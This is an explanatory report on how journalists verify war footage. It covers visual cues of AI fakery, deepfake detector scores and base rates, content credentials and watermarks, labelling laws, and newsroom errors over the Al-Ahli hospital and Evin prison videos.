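A ratio of 4 can justify further work. An investigator who had thought the shooting was as likely as not to have happened would now put the chance at 80%, which is far too low to accuse a named soldier of murder. The investigator can archive the clip, look for a missing-person report or a burial, and ask people who know the area whether they heard of a killing before the clip appeared. Similar clips from unrelated people might later show the same unit or vehicle. If none of this produces further evidence, a newsroom can report that the clip exists and that the location matches, but should say that it has not established whether the killing took place.

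## Judging by eye and by detection software

An investigator who has one clip and no supporting evidence can still examine the picture itself. People look for mistakes a camera could not have made, and detection software checks for statistical traces people can't see. Both methods still catch fakes. For example, *Dated AI video used to falsely claim Iran struck Israeli airport* (Annie Lab, August 2026) pointed to visual inconsistencies in a clip of a supposed strike on Ben Gurion Airport. But both methods also miss fakes and raise false alarms.

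### Letters, bodies and blasts

AI generators learn how things look from huge numbers of pictures and videos, and they tend to make mistakes in small details that have to follow strict rules, such as lettering. In June 2025 a video supposedly showed Tel Aviv high-rises after an Iranian attack. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Authentically Show Tel Aviv High-Rise Buildings Damaged* (2025) noted that the large letters on one tower were illegible, although other distant details were unusually sharp. The tower resembled a real government building, but the inscription didn't match photos of that building. The mismatch is better evidence of fabrication than the illegible letters, because poor video quality could blur a sign but wouldn't change what it says.

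Errors in people's bodies can also reveal fabricated footage. In a 28-second clip of a woman in a rainbow hijab supposedly visiting Iran, PolitiFact found people with the wrong number of fingers and objects passing through bodies. In a clip of Iranian soldiers firing a rocket at an American helicopter, several of the soldiers had nearly the same face, according to The Express Tribune's *Viral video of Iranian soldiers launching rocket at US military helicopter*.

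Generated explosions may also break the laws of physics. James O'Brien, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, examined a video of a supposed Iranian attack on an American base in Qatar. He noticed that the smoke had clean edges and inexplicably good lighting, and that no shockwave followed the blasts, according to Full Fact's *AI-generated video shared with claims it shows Iran attack on US airbase*.

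In 2024, the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* warned that simple cues such as odd hands and unnatural blinking soon go out of date. Suppose 60% of fakes and 1% of real videos contain an impossible hand. Finding one multiplies the odds of a fake by 60, and finding none cuts the odds by more than half. If better generators reduce the 60% to 5%, finding an impossible hand still multiplies the odds by five, but finding none barely changes them. Many people who learned to count fingers in 2023 probably still take normal hands as a sign that a video is real.

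### Four clips, one of them probably real

A careful viewer can easily misread such signs. In December 2025, for example, an Instagram user posted a compilation of four clips that supposedly showed Israeli strikes on Iranian bases. The third clip was probably real, and the other three were AI-generated.

Schenk listed several glitches in the compilation. One object could have been a shelf, a map or a screen. A clock had misshapen digits, and an oddly sized keyboard lay beside headphones with one earpiece each. A desk seemed to be part of the floor, and a running man's shadow seemed to point the wrong way. But the desk and the shadow made sense in a clearer version of the third clip, from Iranian television, which showed the room and its lighting from a better angle.

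Full Fact showed the clips to two specialists in digital forensics, Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo and Hany Farid of Berkeley. In the first clip, Lyu saw a door frame that warped, a map board that seemed to expand and contract, and monitors that stayed still through an explosion. In the second, he saw a man's hand jump to a new position just before the blast. Farid found faults in the perspective of the rooms in the first and fourth clips. An investigator can test perspective with a ruler. In an undistorted picture of a rectangular room, the parallel edges running away from the camera should meet at one point when extended. Generators often get this slightly wrong, and viewers rarely notice.

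Both specialists thought the third clip was probably real. Farid found no evidence of AI generation, and Lyu found none of the unnatural movement he would expect in a generated video. These findings don't prove the clip real, since a better generator might leave no such traces. Its known source is stronger evidence that it is real. Iranian television had broadcast it, and Kasra Aarabi, a researcher at the campaign group United Against Nuclear Iran, told The JC that it came from an air defence base in Tabriz.

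Many of the copies on social media were too grainy to show these mistakes. The earliest one Full Fact could find, on Instagram, was much sharper. Finding the oldest copy therefore helps even when it has no AI label, because it gives the investigator a clearer picture to inspect.

### How reliable is human judgement?

Experiments can measure how often judging by eye succeeds, but published fact-checks can't, because they leave out the fakes that fooled everyone. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey across several countries by Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023) as evidence that people can no longer tell whether media is real or AI-generated. That survey supports pessimism about untrained viewers, but it tested images, audio and text, not video.

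The same paper also measures trained people's accuracy indirectly. Seven people, three experienced at labelling AI content and four research interns, sorted suspicious media from 2024 into real, fake and unknown. The team's leader rechecked a sample that included 243 videos and disagreed with the original label on 6.6% of them. One person said "real" and the other "fake" in only 2.1% of cases. Chandra and colleagues infer that human analysts are right at least 90% of the time.

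That inference is generous, because two people can agree and both be wrong, especially if they trained together. Besides watching each video, the team searched for the original source, read articles by professional fact-checkers and compared short clips with full-length recordings. They excluded whatever they still couldn't classify, so the 90% leaves out the hardest cases. Someone who watches a new clip twice and has nothing to compare it with will probably do considerably worse.

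### What a detector learns

A detector is software that estimates whether AI generated or altered a file. Developers train one by feeding a neural network files they know to be real and files they know to be fake. The network gives each file a score, and the training program adjusts the network slightly to bring its scores closer to the correct labels. After many thousands of files, the network responds to whatever separated the two groups. This may be a faint pattern in the pixels, an unnatural flicker between frames, or an accident of the collection, such as all the fakes having come from one generator.

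Some detectors look for a specific flaw, such as a mismatch between speech and lip movements. Others compare a video with verified recordings of the same public figure. These can work well on a president's speech, but they are no help with an unknown soldier or a burning warehouse. Watermark readers look for a signal that the generator's maker deliberately added.

### What the score means

Most detectors report a percentage, which people naturally read as the probability that the file is fake. In 2026, Soch Fact Check ran a video of a protester shooting at police in Rawalakot, in Pakistan-administered Kashmir, through three tools. Hive gave it a 17% chance of being an AI-generated video, but 49.8% at the three-second mark and 94.8% for AI-generated speech. NVIDIA's detector gave 53.1%, above its 30% threshold for calling a video synthetic, and Undetectable AI gave 65%. Each score is a position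 on that tool's own scale, and the company chooses the threshold. The scores can't all be the probability that the video is fake, since they differ for the same video.

Even a well-calibrated score depends on the files the company used to set it. Suppose that in a test collection with equal numbers of real and fake files, 90% of the files that scored 90 were fake. A score of 90 is then nine times as common among fakes as among real files. If only one in 100 files that reach a news desk is fake, the odds that a file scoring 90 is fake are 9 to 99, or about an 8% chance.

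A single score can also hide differences between clips in the same file. Schenk reports that Hive gave the four-clip compilation a score of 99.8%. That was reasonable for the whole file but would have been wrong for the third clip. An investigator should split a compilation into its clips and test each one.

Agreement between tools is less reassuring than it seems. The Express Tribune got scores of 99.4%, 75% and 97% from three tools for the helicopter video. If the developers trained their detectors on similar data, the tools may share blind spots and false alarms.

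### Why ordinary social media files cause trouble

Compression makes a video smaller by discarding fine detail that viewers are unlikely to miss, which can include many of the traces that detectors rely on. Each time someone uploads a clip to another platform, that platform may compress it again. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) reports that cropping an AI-generated image or lowering its resolution changed one detector's result from fake to authentic. A forger can make either change in seconds, and ordinary users make both without meaning to deceive anyone.

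Filming a screen is worse because the new recording adds real lens blur and sensor noise from the second camera to whatever the screen was showing. This can hide the traces of fabrication in a fake and give genuine footage strange blurring that looks like tampering. The new recording also lacks the original file's metadata.

Harmless editing also causes false alarms. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a video that prosecutors in Georgia included in their evidence against protesters. It had blurred sections and a red circle around a key area. Software flagged it as AI, and human experts had to explain that the blurring and the circle were ordinary editing marks. Inpainting, by contrast, is very hard to detect because it may change only a small part of a picture.

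Detectors are also less reliable on subjects that were rare in their training data. Many were built to examine faces, so they are of little use to investigators checking war footage of explosions, fires or night-time fighting. anlen and Wojciak report that popular datasets consisted largely of white faces and that detectors were more likely to label non-white faces as fake.

New generators cause the same problem. A detector trained on the output of last year's generators may miss fakes made with newer ones. Developers can retrain it once they have enough correctly labelled examples from a new generator, but by then forgers may have been using that generator for months.

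### Measured performance

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed how misleading detectors' laboratory scores could be. Chandra and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages.

A detector's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. GenConViT, an open-source video detector, had an AUC of 0.96 on its original tests but 0.63 on this collection. Another, FTCN, fell from 0.87 to 0.50.

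The best commercial detectors correctly classified 78% of the videos, 89% of the audio and 82% of the images. Retraining on part of the collection raised GenConViT's accuracy on video to 75%. Retraining also helped with videos made by diffusion, the technique behind generators such as OpenAI's Sora. GenConViT and FTCN were on average 21.3% less accurate on those videos than on others before retraining, and 5.4% less accurate afterwards. But the retrained detectors still struggled with changes outside the face, such as altered objects or locations.

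People had submitted these files because they were hard to judge, so a random sample of videos would have been easier for the detectors. But the researchers made the test easier in another way by removing every video without a realistic human face. The results therefore can't show how the detectors would have done on a missile strike filmed from a balcony.

### A 2026 test that starts where eyesight fails

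*When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) introduces EVID-Bench, a benchmark of 222 manipulated videos. Some contain swapped faces, AI-generated segments or altered objects. Others use only real footage, which nine professional editors cut, reordered or spliced to tell a false story.

Three computer scientists first checked that each manipulation looked convincing. The researchers then showed the videos to two leading AI models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and revised or discarded any video in which either model detected the manipulation by sight. The benchmark can't show how often these models miss manipulated videos in general, because the selection guaranteed that both would miss these.

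It does measure whether searching helps. Nine models could search the web for related videos, compare them with the suspicious one and explain what was false. Each suspicious video had three to five false points, and a model had to find them all to solve the video. GPT-5.5 did best, finding 61.43% of the false points and solving 43.24% of the videos.

The average combines very different results for different types of manipulation. When editors had exaggerated or played down a real event by mixing in other footage, GPT-5.5 found 98.91% of the false points. With AI-generated changes, it found between 11% and 17%, depending on the type. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at swapped faces but still found only 30.6% of the false points. One common error was to find the real source video but mistake the AI-generated material for footage that an editor had spliced in.

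Like reverse image search, the models could find published real footage, but not an original for something that AI had invented. All nine models are at least six months old, so newer ones may already score higher. Because EVID-Bench has no unaltered videos, it doesn't show how often a model would wrongly flag a genuine one as fake.

### The cases that reach WITNESS

In March 2023, WITNESS launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers with specialists who can analyse suspicious files. In its pilot phase, the network had about 40 experts from universities and companies, according to GIJN.

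WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* reports that detection tools failed or gave unreliable results in 36% of the force's cases, which anlen and Wojciak date to between March 2023 and April 2025. The overview doesn't give the total, but WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* says the research drew on more than 40 real-world cases. If the percentage refers to all of them, that is about 15 cases.

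The sample is small, and 64% of the cases were audio recordings. Only 31%, or roughly a dozen, were videos, so the 36% is poor evidence about video. The cases were also harder than average, because people turn to a specialist network when simpler checks haven't worked. Still, the experts had some of the most advanced tools available, which most newsrooms don't have. In a third of the cases they also used other methods, such as examining metadata or tracking related accounts.

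Free public tools can do worse. In a Mexican case, journalists tested an original photo and a manipulated version with several of them and got conflicting results. One tool flagged the original as manipulated. The force's experts, using better software, correctly identified the fake.

### When a flag is usually wrong

Suppose a desk buys a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real files. How much the desk can trust a flag depends on the base rate, the share of incoming items that are fake.

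If 1% of 10,000 items are fake, the detector flags 90 of the 100 fakes, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 real items, which is 495. Only 90 of its 585 flags are correct, or about 15%. It passes the other 9,415 items, of which 10 are fake.

If half the items are fake, the detector flags 4,500 fakes and 250 real files, so about 95% of its flags are right. But it also passes 500 fakes and 4,750 real files, so 9.5% of the items it passes are fake.

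| Share of items that are fake | Flags that are right | Passed items that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

The detector is the same in every row. When fakes are rare, most of the footage it flags is genuine, and a journalist who trusts the flags will wrongly reject it. When fakes are common, the greater danger is trusting fakes that the detector passes. A news desk that learned to clear footage on the strength of a pass when fakes were rare could keep doing so for years after the practice stopped being safe.

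Most desks don't know their base rate, the share of the clips they test that are fake, and they can't work it out from counts of published fact-checks. The rate depends on what a desk sends to the detector. If journalists test everything from their own correspondents, fakes will be rare and most flags will be false alarms. If they test only clips from anonymous accounts that already look suspicious, a flag is more likely to be right, but so many of the clips are fake that a pass is less reliable.

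Many real detectors are worse than this imaginary one. Suppose a tool correctly classifies 78% of real files and 78% of fakes, roughly the best commercial result for video in 2024. If 1% of the files it checked were fake, only about 3% of the files it flagged would be fake. If half were fake, 22% of the files it passed as real would be fake.

### The Borhan Street video

The video of an Israeli strike near Tajrish Square in Tehran is a good test of all these methods because capable people examined it and reached different conclusions. The strike took place at around 15:30 on 15 June 2025. According to *New Tehran blast video emphasizes Israeli war's civilian toll* (Sinaiee, 2025), the 12-second video, apparently from a traffic camera, shows two explosions about a second apart. The first hits a building, and the second throws cars at an intersection into the air.

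Sources disagree about when Iranian media first showed the video. The Reuters Institute piece on open-source methods and Alimardani and Gregory's *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (2025), both by WITNESS staff, give 15 June. But The New Arab's *Iran says video of Tehran strike proves Israeli 'war crime'* (2025), published on 4 July, reports that the state broadcaster's news agency aired it that Thursday, 3 July. Sinaiee also gives Thursday, and Ynetnews' *Cars in Quds Square flew into the air* places the release more than a week after the war ended on 24 June.

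Some reports say Borhan Street and others Tajrish or Quds Square, but their descriptions match so closely that they almost certainly refer to the same video. The early July reports are more convincing, and 15 June is probably the date of the strike. But Wojciak and anlen write that the force received the video for analysis in June, so either that date is also wrong or a copy was circulating before the broadcast.

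The geolocation described earlier was the first evidence that the video was authentic. BBC Persian's *What do we see in the new video of the Israeli attack* (2025) also compared the video with pictures of the damage from the same day and of repairs a few days later. It judged the video authentic, as did Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking site. Farid found no conclusive signs of fakery.

The specialists in WITNESS's force, by contrast, saw signs that the recording had been altered, though they did not doubt that the attack had happened. Some of their advanced tools found evidence of generative AI, and they also pointed to the blurred patches and the way the motorcycles and pedestrians reacted to the blast.

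Neither side's evidence is decisive. An altered version of a real traffic video would show the right buildings and could show the right craters. If the release date was 3 July, pictures of the damage had been public for more than two weeks, so a forger could have worked from them. But the force was analysing a film of a CCTV screen, with no metadata and no useful faces. Detectors are least reliable in those conditions, and filming a screen can itself cause blurring. Few people have seen enough explosions at crowded junctions to judge whether a motorcycle's movement in one looks realistic.

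The video is more likely genuine than not, because re-recording could explain much of what worried the experts, and nobody has found an unaltered version that differs from it. WITNESS still treats the case as unresolved, reasonably. A journalist later published a higher-quality copy, which could help show whether the blurring was in the scene or came from filming the screen. The original file from the camera system or a second camera's recording of the same few seconds would be more useful.

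## Signed credentials and generator watermarks

If the traffic camera in Tehran had signed its recording, anyone with the original file could have checked whether it had been altered since. Content credentials make this possible by attaching signed data to a file that records how it was made and edited. They follow an open standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). AI companies also use watermarks, signals that a generator hides in its output so that a matching tool can recognise it. A verifier can learn more from either than from a detector's score, but most footage that reaches a news desk probably has neither.

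### How a file gets its credentials

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a real warehouse fire with a camera that supports the standard. The camera computes a hash of the picture, as CIR does when it archives a video. It combines the hash with a record of how the picture was made, such as the camera model and the time, and signs both with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without the private key. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls the signed package a manifest.

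The photographer then crops the picture in an editing program. The crop changes the file, so the first hash no longer matches. On export, the program adds a second manifest and signs it with a different key. This manifest contains a new hash, an entry for the crop and a link to the first manifest. C2PA recommends adding manifests only at significant moments such as an export, because each one takes time to sign and check.

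To verify the chain, a reading program tests the latest signature and time-stamp and checks whether anyone has revoked the signer's certificate, which links the public key to a company. It also tests the earlier manifests and compares the picture's hash with the recorded one. The program looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers, and a separate list covers time-stamp services (C2PA, 2025).

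### What a valid signature leaves open

If every check passes, a verifier knows whose device or program signed the file, and that nobody has changed the protected parts since. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, points out that a file can have an unprotected "exclusion range" in which changes go undetected. It also criticises advocates who have overstated what credentials can do, since C2PA did not design them to determine authenticity.

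AI generators also sign their output, with a record that AI made it, so a valid signature doesn't mean that a camera took the picture. A verifier has to read the record and not just look for a badge.

A photo signed by a real camera can still mislead. If actors stage a massacre, the camera will sign an accurate picture of the staged scene. If a forger displays the generated warehouse fire on a good monitor and photographs the screen, the camera will sign that too. The signature also does not cover a caption that someone adds later.

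A thief who obtains a private key can sign fabrications in the camera maker's name. The maker can revoke the certificate after discovering the theft, but verifiers will doubt genuine pictures signed with the same key unless a trusted time-stamp shows that they were signed earlier. *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that signing software will also sign fake video if someone feeds it into the device.

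Apple tried to close that gap with Reference Image, a photo mode it announced with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) describes how it works. Gregory has long worked on such tools at WITNESS, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

Each iPhone camera sensor creates its own key in the factory. In Reference mode, the sensor signs the raw picture data and the earliest possible capture time before any software can handle them. The phone's security chip signs details such as the zoom, and the phone adds the latest possible capture time soon afterwards. Apple calls the result a "digital negative". If the user chooses to develop it, Apple's servers check the signatures, turn the data into a viewable picture and sign that picture.

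Apple also looks for data that its sensors shouldn't physically produce, and can revoke every picture from a suspicious sensor. But Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the company checks for photos of screens, a check that specialist capture apps have made for some time. Developers raised the same objection, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

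### How a generator's watermark works

*SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google's watermark, SynthID, as an encoder that adds a signal to a finished picture and a matching decoder that looks for it later. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, other companies can use it with their own generators.

A much simpler watermark shows how an invisible signal can survive compression. Suppose a picture has a million pixels, and the encoder makes each one brighter or darker by a single step out of 256, following a secret random pattern. The decoder measures how far each pixel is above or below the picture's average brightness. It adds that number to a running total where the pattern brightened the pixel and subtracts it where the pattern darkened the pixel.

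In an unmarked picture with ordinary contrast, the additions and subtractions mostly cancel, and the total is usually within 100,000 of zero. In a marked picture, the million tiny changes all count in the same direction and add a million to the total. If compression destroyed 70% of the signal, the remaining 300,000 would still stand out. Cropping would defeat this simple version because the pixels would no longer line up with the pattern, so practical systems need a sturdier design.

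A watermark holds much less information than a manifest, but it is harder to lose. OpenAI has attached content credentials to images since 2024 and added SynthID watermarks in May 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploads, resizing and screenshots can destroy credentials, but that a watermark is more likely to survive. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) suggests using the surviving watermark to find a fuller record stored elsewhere. If the watermark and the record disagree, a verifier has a reason to investigate.

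### When the reader finds something

On 28 February 2026, Iranian state media reported that American and Israeli air strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. An image then circulated that supposedly showed him lying under rubble. Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, uploaded it to Google's SynthID tool, which found the watermark. The result showed that the image was AI-generated, but not whether Khamenei was dead.

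The tool also found a watermark in the forged satellite image of the American naval base in Bahrain, and the result was that Google's AI had generated "all or part" of the picture. The difference between all and part matters because someone might use Google's AI to sharpen a genuine photo or remove a lamp post from it. The watermark would then be evidence of editing, and the verifier would still have to find out what had changed. Full Fact detected Google's watermark in a video of voters on the street and found other signs that the video could not be trusted.

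If a watermark reader finds nothing, the picture may be real, it may come from a generator that uses a different watermark or none, or someone may have removed the watermark. OpenAI's public checking tool therefore reports no firm conclusion when it finds no credentials or watermark. OpenAI designed the tool to recognise only files from its own products, and it supports images, audio and PDFs, so it is little help with a video from an unknown source.

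People can also mislead such tools deliberately. In August 2026, Indicator reported that it found public detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

### Which devices and platforms take part

Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with content credentials in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Dream machine* (2026) reports that most major camera makers and editing platforms supported the standard by late 2025. Google has built it into the Pixel phone's camera, while Apple uses its own system. That support doesn't mean most new photos are signed. In *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026), Hany Farid told Axios that Apple's feature will take time to spread because people need a new phone and must choose to use the mode.

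Nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, claim to look for credentials, watermarks or similar signals in AI content, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026). Auditors have tested how often labels appear by uploading AI-generated files. Indicator did this in 2025 and 2026. In *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded material from ten generators to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and also examined existing posts.

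| Audit | Material | Share with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 AI posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos | 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about 50% on YouTube, about 33% on TikTok, 14% on Instagram |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Uploads with standard AI signals | 61% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Deepfakes already on the four platforms | 33% |

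Labelling seems to be improving, but the 61% can't be compared directly with Indicator's results because it covers only files that carried a standard signal. Some of Indicator's files had no content credentials. Meta AI marked its images with a different metadata field, which Instagram sometimes recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC.

The last row is more relevant to a news desk. Two-thirds of the deepfakes that experts identified had no label from the platform, and these had a median of 160,000 views. However, Rijsbosch and colleagues included in this count convincing fakes made without AI, such as game footage, which a platform that looks only for AI signals would miss. They also found that platforms commonly strip the signals after upload, so a journalist who downloads the clip can't read them even if the platform did.

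Labels can also mislead viewers. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labels made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI, and more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label.

Watermarking largely fails with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the watermark is added in a separate step after generation, a user can leave that step out. A company that runs a generator as an online service could keep records of which account made each file, but *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that this fails when people run open-source tools on their own computers.

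### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act now requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

Since August, people who use AI to make a deepfake have also had to visibly disclose that they used it. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and could pass for authentic. The fabricated warehouse fire would qualify. But the Act exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, an exemption that Rijsbosch and colleagues think could cover a large share of social media users.

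The largest platforms have a looser duty under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. They must reduce the serious risks their services create. The law lists labelling deepfakes as one possible measure but doesn't require it.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs have signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). The list of signatories doesn't include Sand.ai or Kling, whose video generators are among the newest. Not signing doesn't exempt a company from the Act, though it may make compliance harder to check.

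Rijsbosch and colleagues report that China and California also have laws on marking or disclosing AI content. In March, Indicator listed India, South Korea and Vietnam among the places that had approved such rules or were about to introduce them. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI disclosure label* that certain adverts now need a label in the EU, India, China and New York. These laws are unlikely to stop a forger who is already willing to break the law.

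### The dispute over witnesses without credentials

Because forgers can avoid marking their fakes, some people prefer to focus on proving that real footage is real. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has argued for "fingerprinting real media" at capture. The article *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義* (小寺, 2026), which discusses Ukraine's public broadcaster, describes a similar shift in what people expect from C2PA.

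anlen and Alimardani (2026), in *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, propose that photo agencies start with basic requirements, after social media users wrongly dismissed authentic press photos from Tehran as AI-generated. Agencies are a sensible place to begin, because their photographers usually work under their own names and can plan which equipment to use. A credential can't stop a supplier from deceiving an agency about what a picture shows, however.

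Critics fear that a signature could identify a witness who filmed a killing or other abuse. Supporters reply that proving a device captured the footage doesn't require a name. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* treats a named person's endorsement as a separate addition to the signature from the device or program. C2PA also lets people remove details from the record, as long as the next manifest records the removal. Apple puts the same signature on every developed Reference Image and doesn't rely on location data.

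These protections are real but limited. The undeveloped negative on an iPhone is specific to that device, so police who seized the phone could link the picture to it, though they would probably find the ordinary photo there anyway. In comments collected by InfoQ, developers also said that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. During an internet shutdown like the one in Iran, where connectivity fell to 1% of its usual level, a witness might be unable to develop the picture for weeks.

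Capture apps can help people who don't have a new phone. ProofMode grew out of an app that WITNESS and the Guardian Project began building about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. But a witness has to install a capture app before the event, and a bystander who sees a shooting will usually open the normal camera.

The other fear is that people will stop believing footage without credentials. Supporters reply that missing credentials prove nothing, which is true only while few genuine recordings have them. Suppose no fabricated clip has a camera's credentials. If 2% of genuine clips have them, missing credentials have a likelihood ratio of 0.98 and lower the probability that a clip is genuine from 50% to 49%. If 90% of genuine clips have them, the ratio is 0.10 and the probability falls from 50% to 9%.

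So the critics are right that wider adoption would make unsigned footage more suspicious. The best reply is for a desk to use the share of genuine clips that carry credentials among people in the witness's situation. If 90% of genuine clips from London carry credentials but only 5% of those from a Sudanese village do, the ratio for an unsigned clip from the village is 0.95, and its chance of being real barely changes, from 50% to 49%. A desk that used the London figure would put that chance at 9% and would probably reject the clip.

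## What went wrong in three newsroom cases

Newsrooms with experienced verification staff still make serious mistakes. After the explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital in 2023, several drew conclusions that the footage could not support. In 2025, such newsrooms published a probably fabricated video of an explosion at Tehran's Evin prison, although the air strike it supposedly showed was real. In early 2026, fake photos of Iran reached them through picture agencies they trusted.

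### Al-Ahli hospital, October 2023

The explosion happened at 6:59 p.m. on 17 October. Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry blamed an Israeli air strike. Soon afterwards the *New York Times* led its website with the headline "Israeli Airstrike Hits Gaza Hospital, Killing 500, Palestinian Health Ministry Says", according to Poynter (2023). On air, the BBC's Jon Donnison suggested that little other than an Israeli strike could explain such an explosion, according to Rose (2024) in *Why does Verify need to employ over 60 members of staff?*, an article critical of the BBC.

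The *Times* softened its headline as more information arrived. *Governments and International Organizations Leave the Record Uncorrected* (Pompilio and Wittes, 2023) quotes a later version in which "strike" had become "blast". The newspaper's editors later wrote that the text at the top of the website had changed within two hours. Stoll (2023) disputes that they fixed the problem immediately, in *New York Times Editors’ Note on Gaza Hospital Coverage Is as Phony*.

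The mistake was inferring the cause from an official's statement. Health officials can know within minutes that people have died, but identifying a munition usually means examining the crater and any fragments, and these officials answered to one side in the war. The *Times* attributed the claim to them, so the headline was literally accurate. But its editors acknowledged on 23 October that the early coverage "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas" and had not made clear that nobody could verify them yet.

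The bystander videos were genuine, but they could not settle whose munition had started the fire, because a burning car park looks much the same either way. They did help to show that the explosion had hit the car park rather than the hospital building. The early figure of more than 500 dead came from a mistranslation of a report that had also counted the injured. The health ministry later gave a toll of 471, while an American intelligence report put it at the low end of a range from 100 to 300, according to VOA.

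Within a few hours, Israel said that a rocket fired by Palestinian Islamic Jihad had gone astray. It released videos, an alleged recording of two Hamas operatives and drone images that it said showed no crater. But Human Rights Watch (2023) published an aerial photo that shows a crater on a path in the hospital grounds. The crater doesn't establish who was responsible, but journalists had good reason to treat both sides' evidence carefully.

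Visual investigation teams then reached conflicting conclusions. According to Pompilio and Wittes, the *Wall Street Journal*, the Associated Press and CNN supported the theory that a rocket from Gaza had failed. Forensic Architecture, a university research group, thought the munition had come from the Israeli side. Al Jazeera concluded that an Israeli missile had brought down a Palestinian rocket, and Britain's Channel 4 News cast doubt on both Hamas's account and Israel's.

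The *Times* found that a widely shared video that seemed to show the stray rocket actually showed a missile launched from Israel, which had exploded at least 3.2 kilometres from the hospital, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel-Palestine war*. Anyone who treated it as footage of the rocket that hit the hospital had confused two separate events.

This mistake is easy to make with a single camera, which records an object's direction but not its distance. A flash 1 kilometre away and a flash 5 kilometres away can appear at the same point in the picture. Investigators could tell them apart with footage from a second camera or by timing the delay before the bang, which is more than nine seconds at 3.2 kilometres.

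Columbia Journalism Review reports that outlets including the Associated Press and CNN then amended their coverage or added editors' notes. The finding about the missile removed one piece of evidence that a failed Palestinian rocket had hit the hospital, but it did not show that Israel had hit it.

In November, Human Rights Watch relied on other footage. One video showed a barrage of Palestinian rockets launched about 5 kilometres southwest of the hospital. Another, filmed 160 metres from the hospital, recorded a sound just before the explosion that was typical of a munition with a motor. The organisation concluded that the explosion was apparently caused by a rocket-propelled munition of a kind Palestinian armed groups commonly use. American, British and French intelligence also judged that the munition was probably launched from within Gaza, according to Poynter. Rose reports that Forensic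 Architecture has since accepted that it was wrong about specifics of the attack.

A misfired Palestinian rocket is therefore the best-supported explanation. Human Rights Watch still wanted further investigation into who had launched it. Fragments might help, but a senior Hamas official told the *Times* that nothing was left of the munition.

### Evin prison, June 2025

On 23 June 2025, Israel bombed Evin prison, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, posted a six-second black-and-white clip on X, apparently from a security camera, that showed the entrance gate exploding. The *New York Times*, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD were among the many outlets that used or referred to the clip, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025).

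The facts that seemed to support the clip did not show that a camera had recorded the explosion. The gate matched pictures of the real one, including on Street View, but a forger can start from a real photo of the right place. Israel said it had attacked the prison, and Iran's judiciary confirmed it. DW thinks the clip fooled people largely because the attack was real. As a minister, Saar could confirm that his country carried out the strike, but the caption DW quotes from his post gives no source for the video.

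The best clue was the shrubs beside the gate, which were bare even though it was June. News photos taken after the attack showed the prison's trees and bushes in full leaf. Investigators found the same bare shrubs in a photo that Voice of America's Persian service had used in May 2023 and that had apparently been on X since that January. The same tiles were missing from the left side of the entrance in both. The tiles alone would be weak evidence, since a damaged wall can go unrepaired for two years, but shrubs would have grown in that time. Alimardani and Gregory instead trace the source images to an article from 2021. Both dates are well before the strike, so the disagreement doesn't affect the conclusion.

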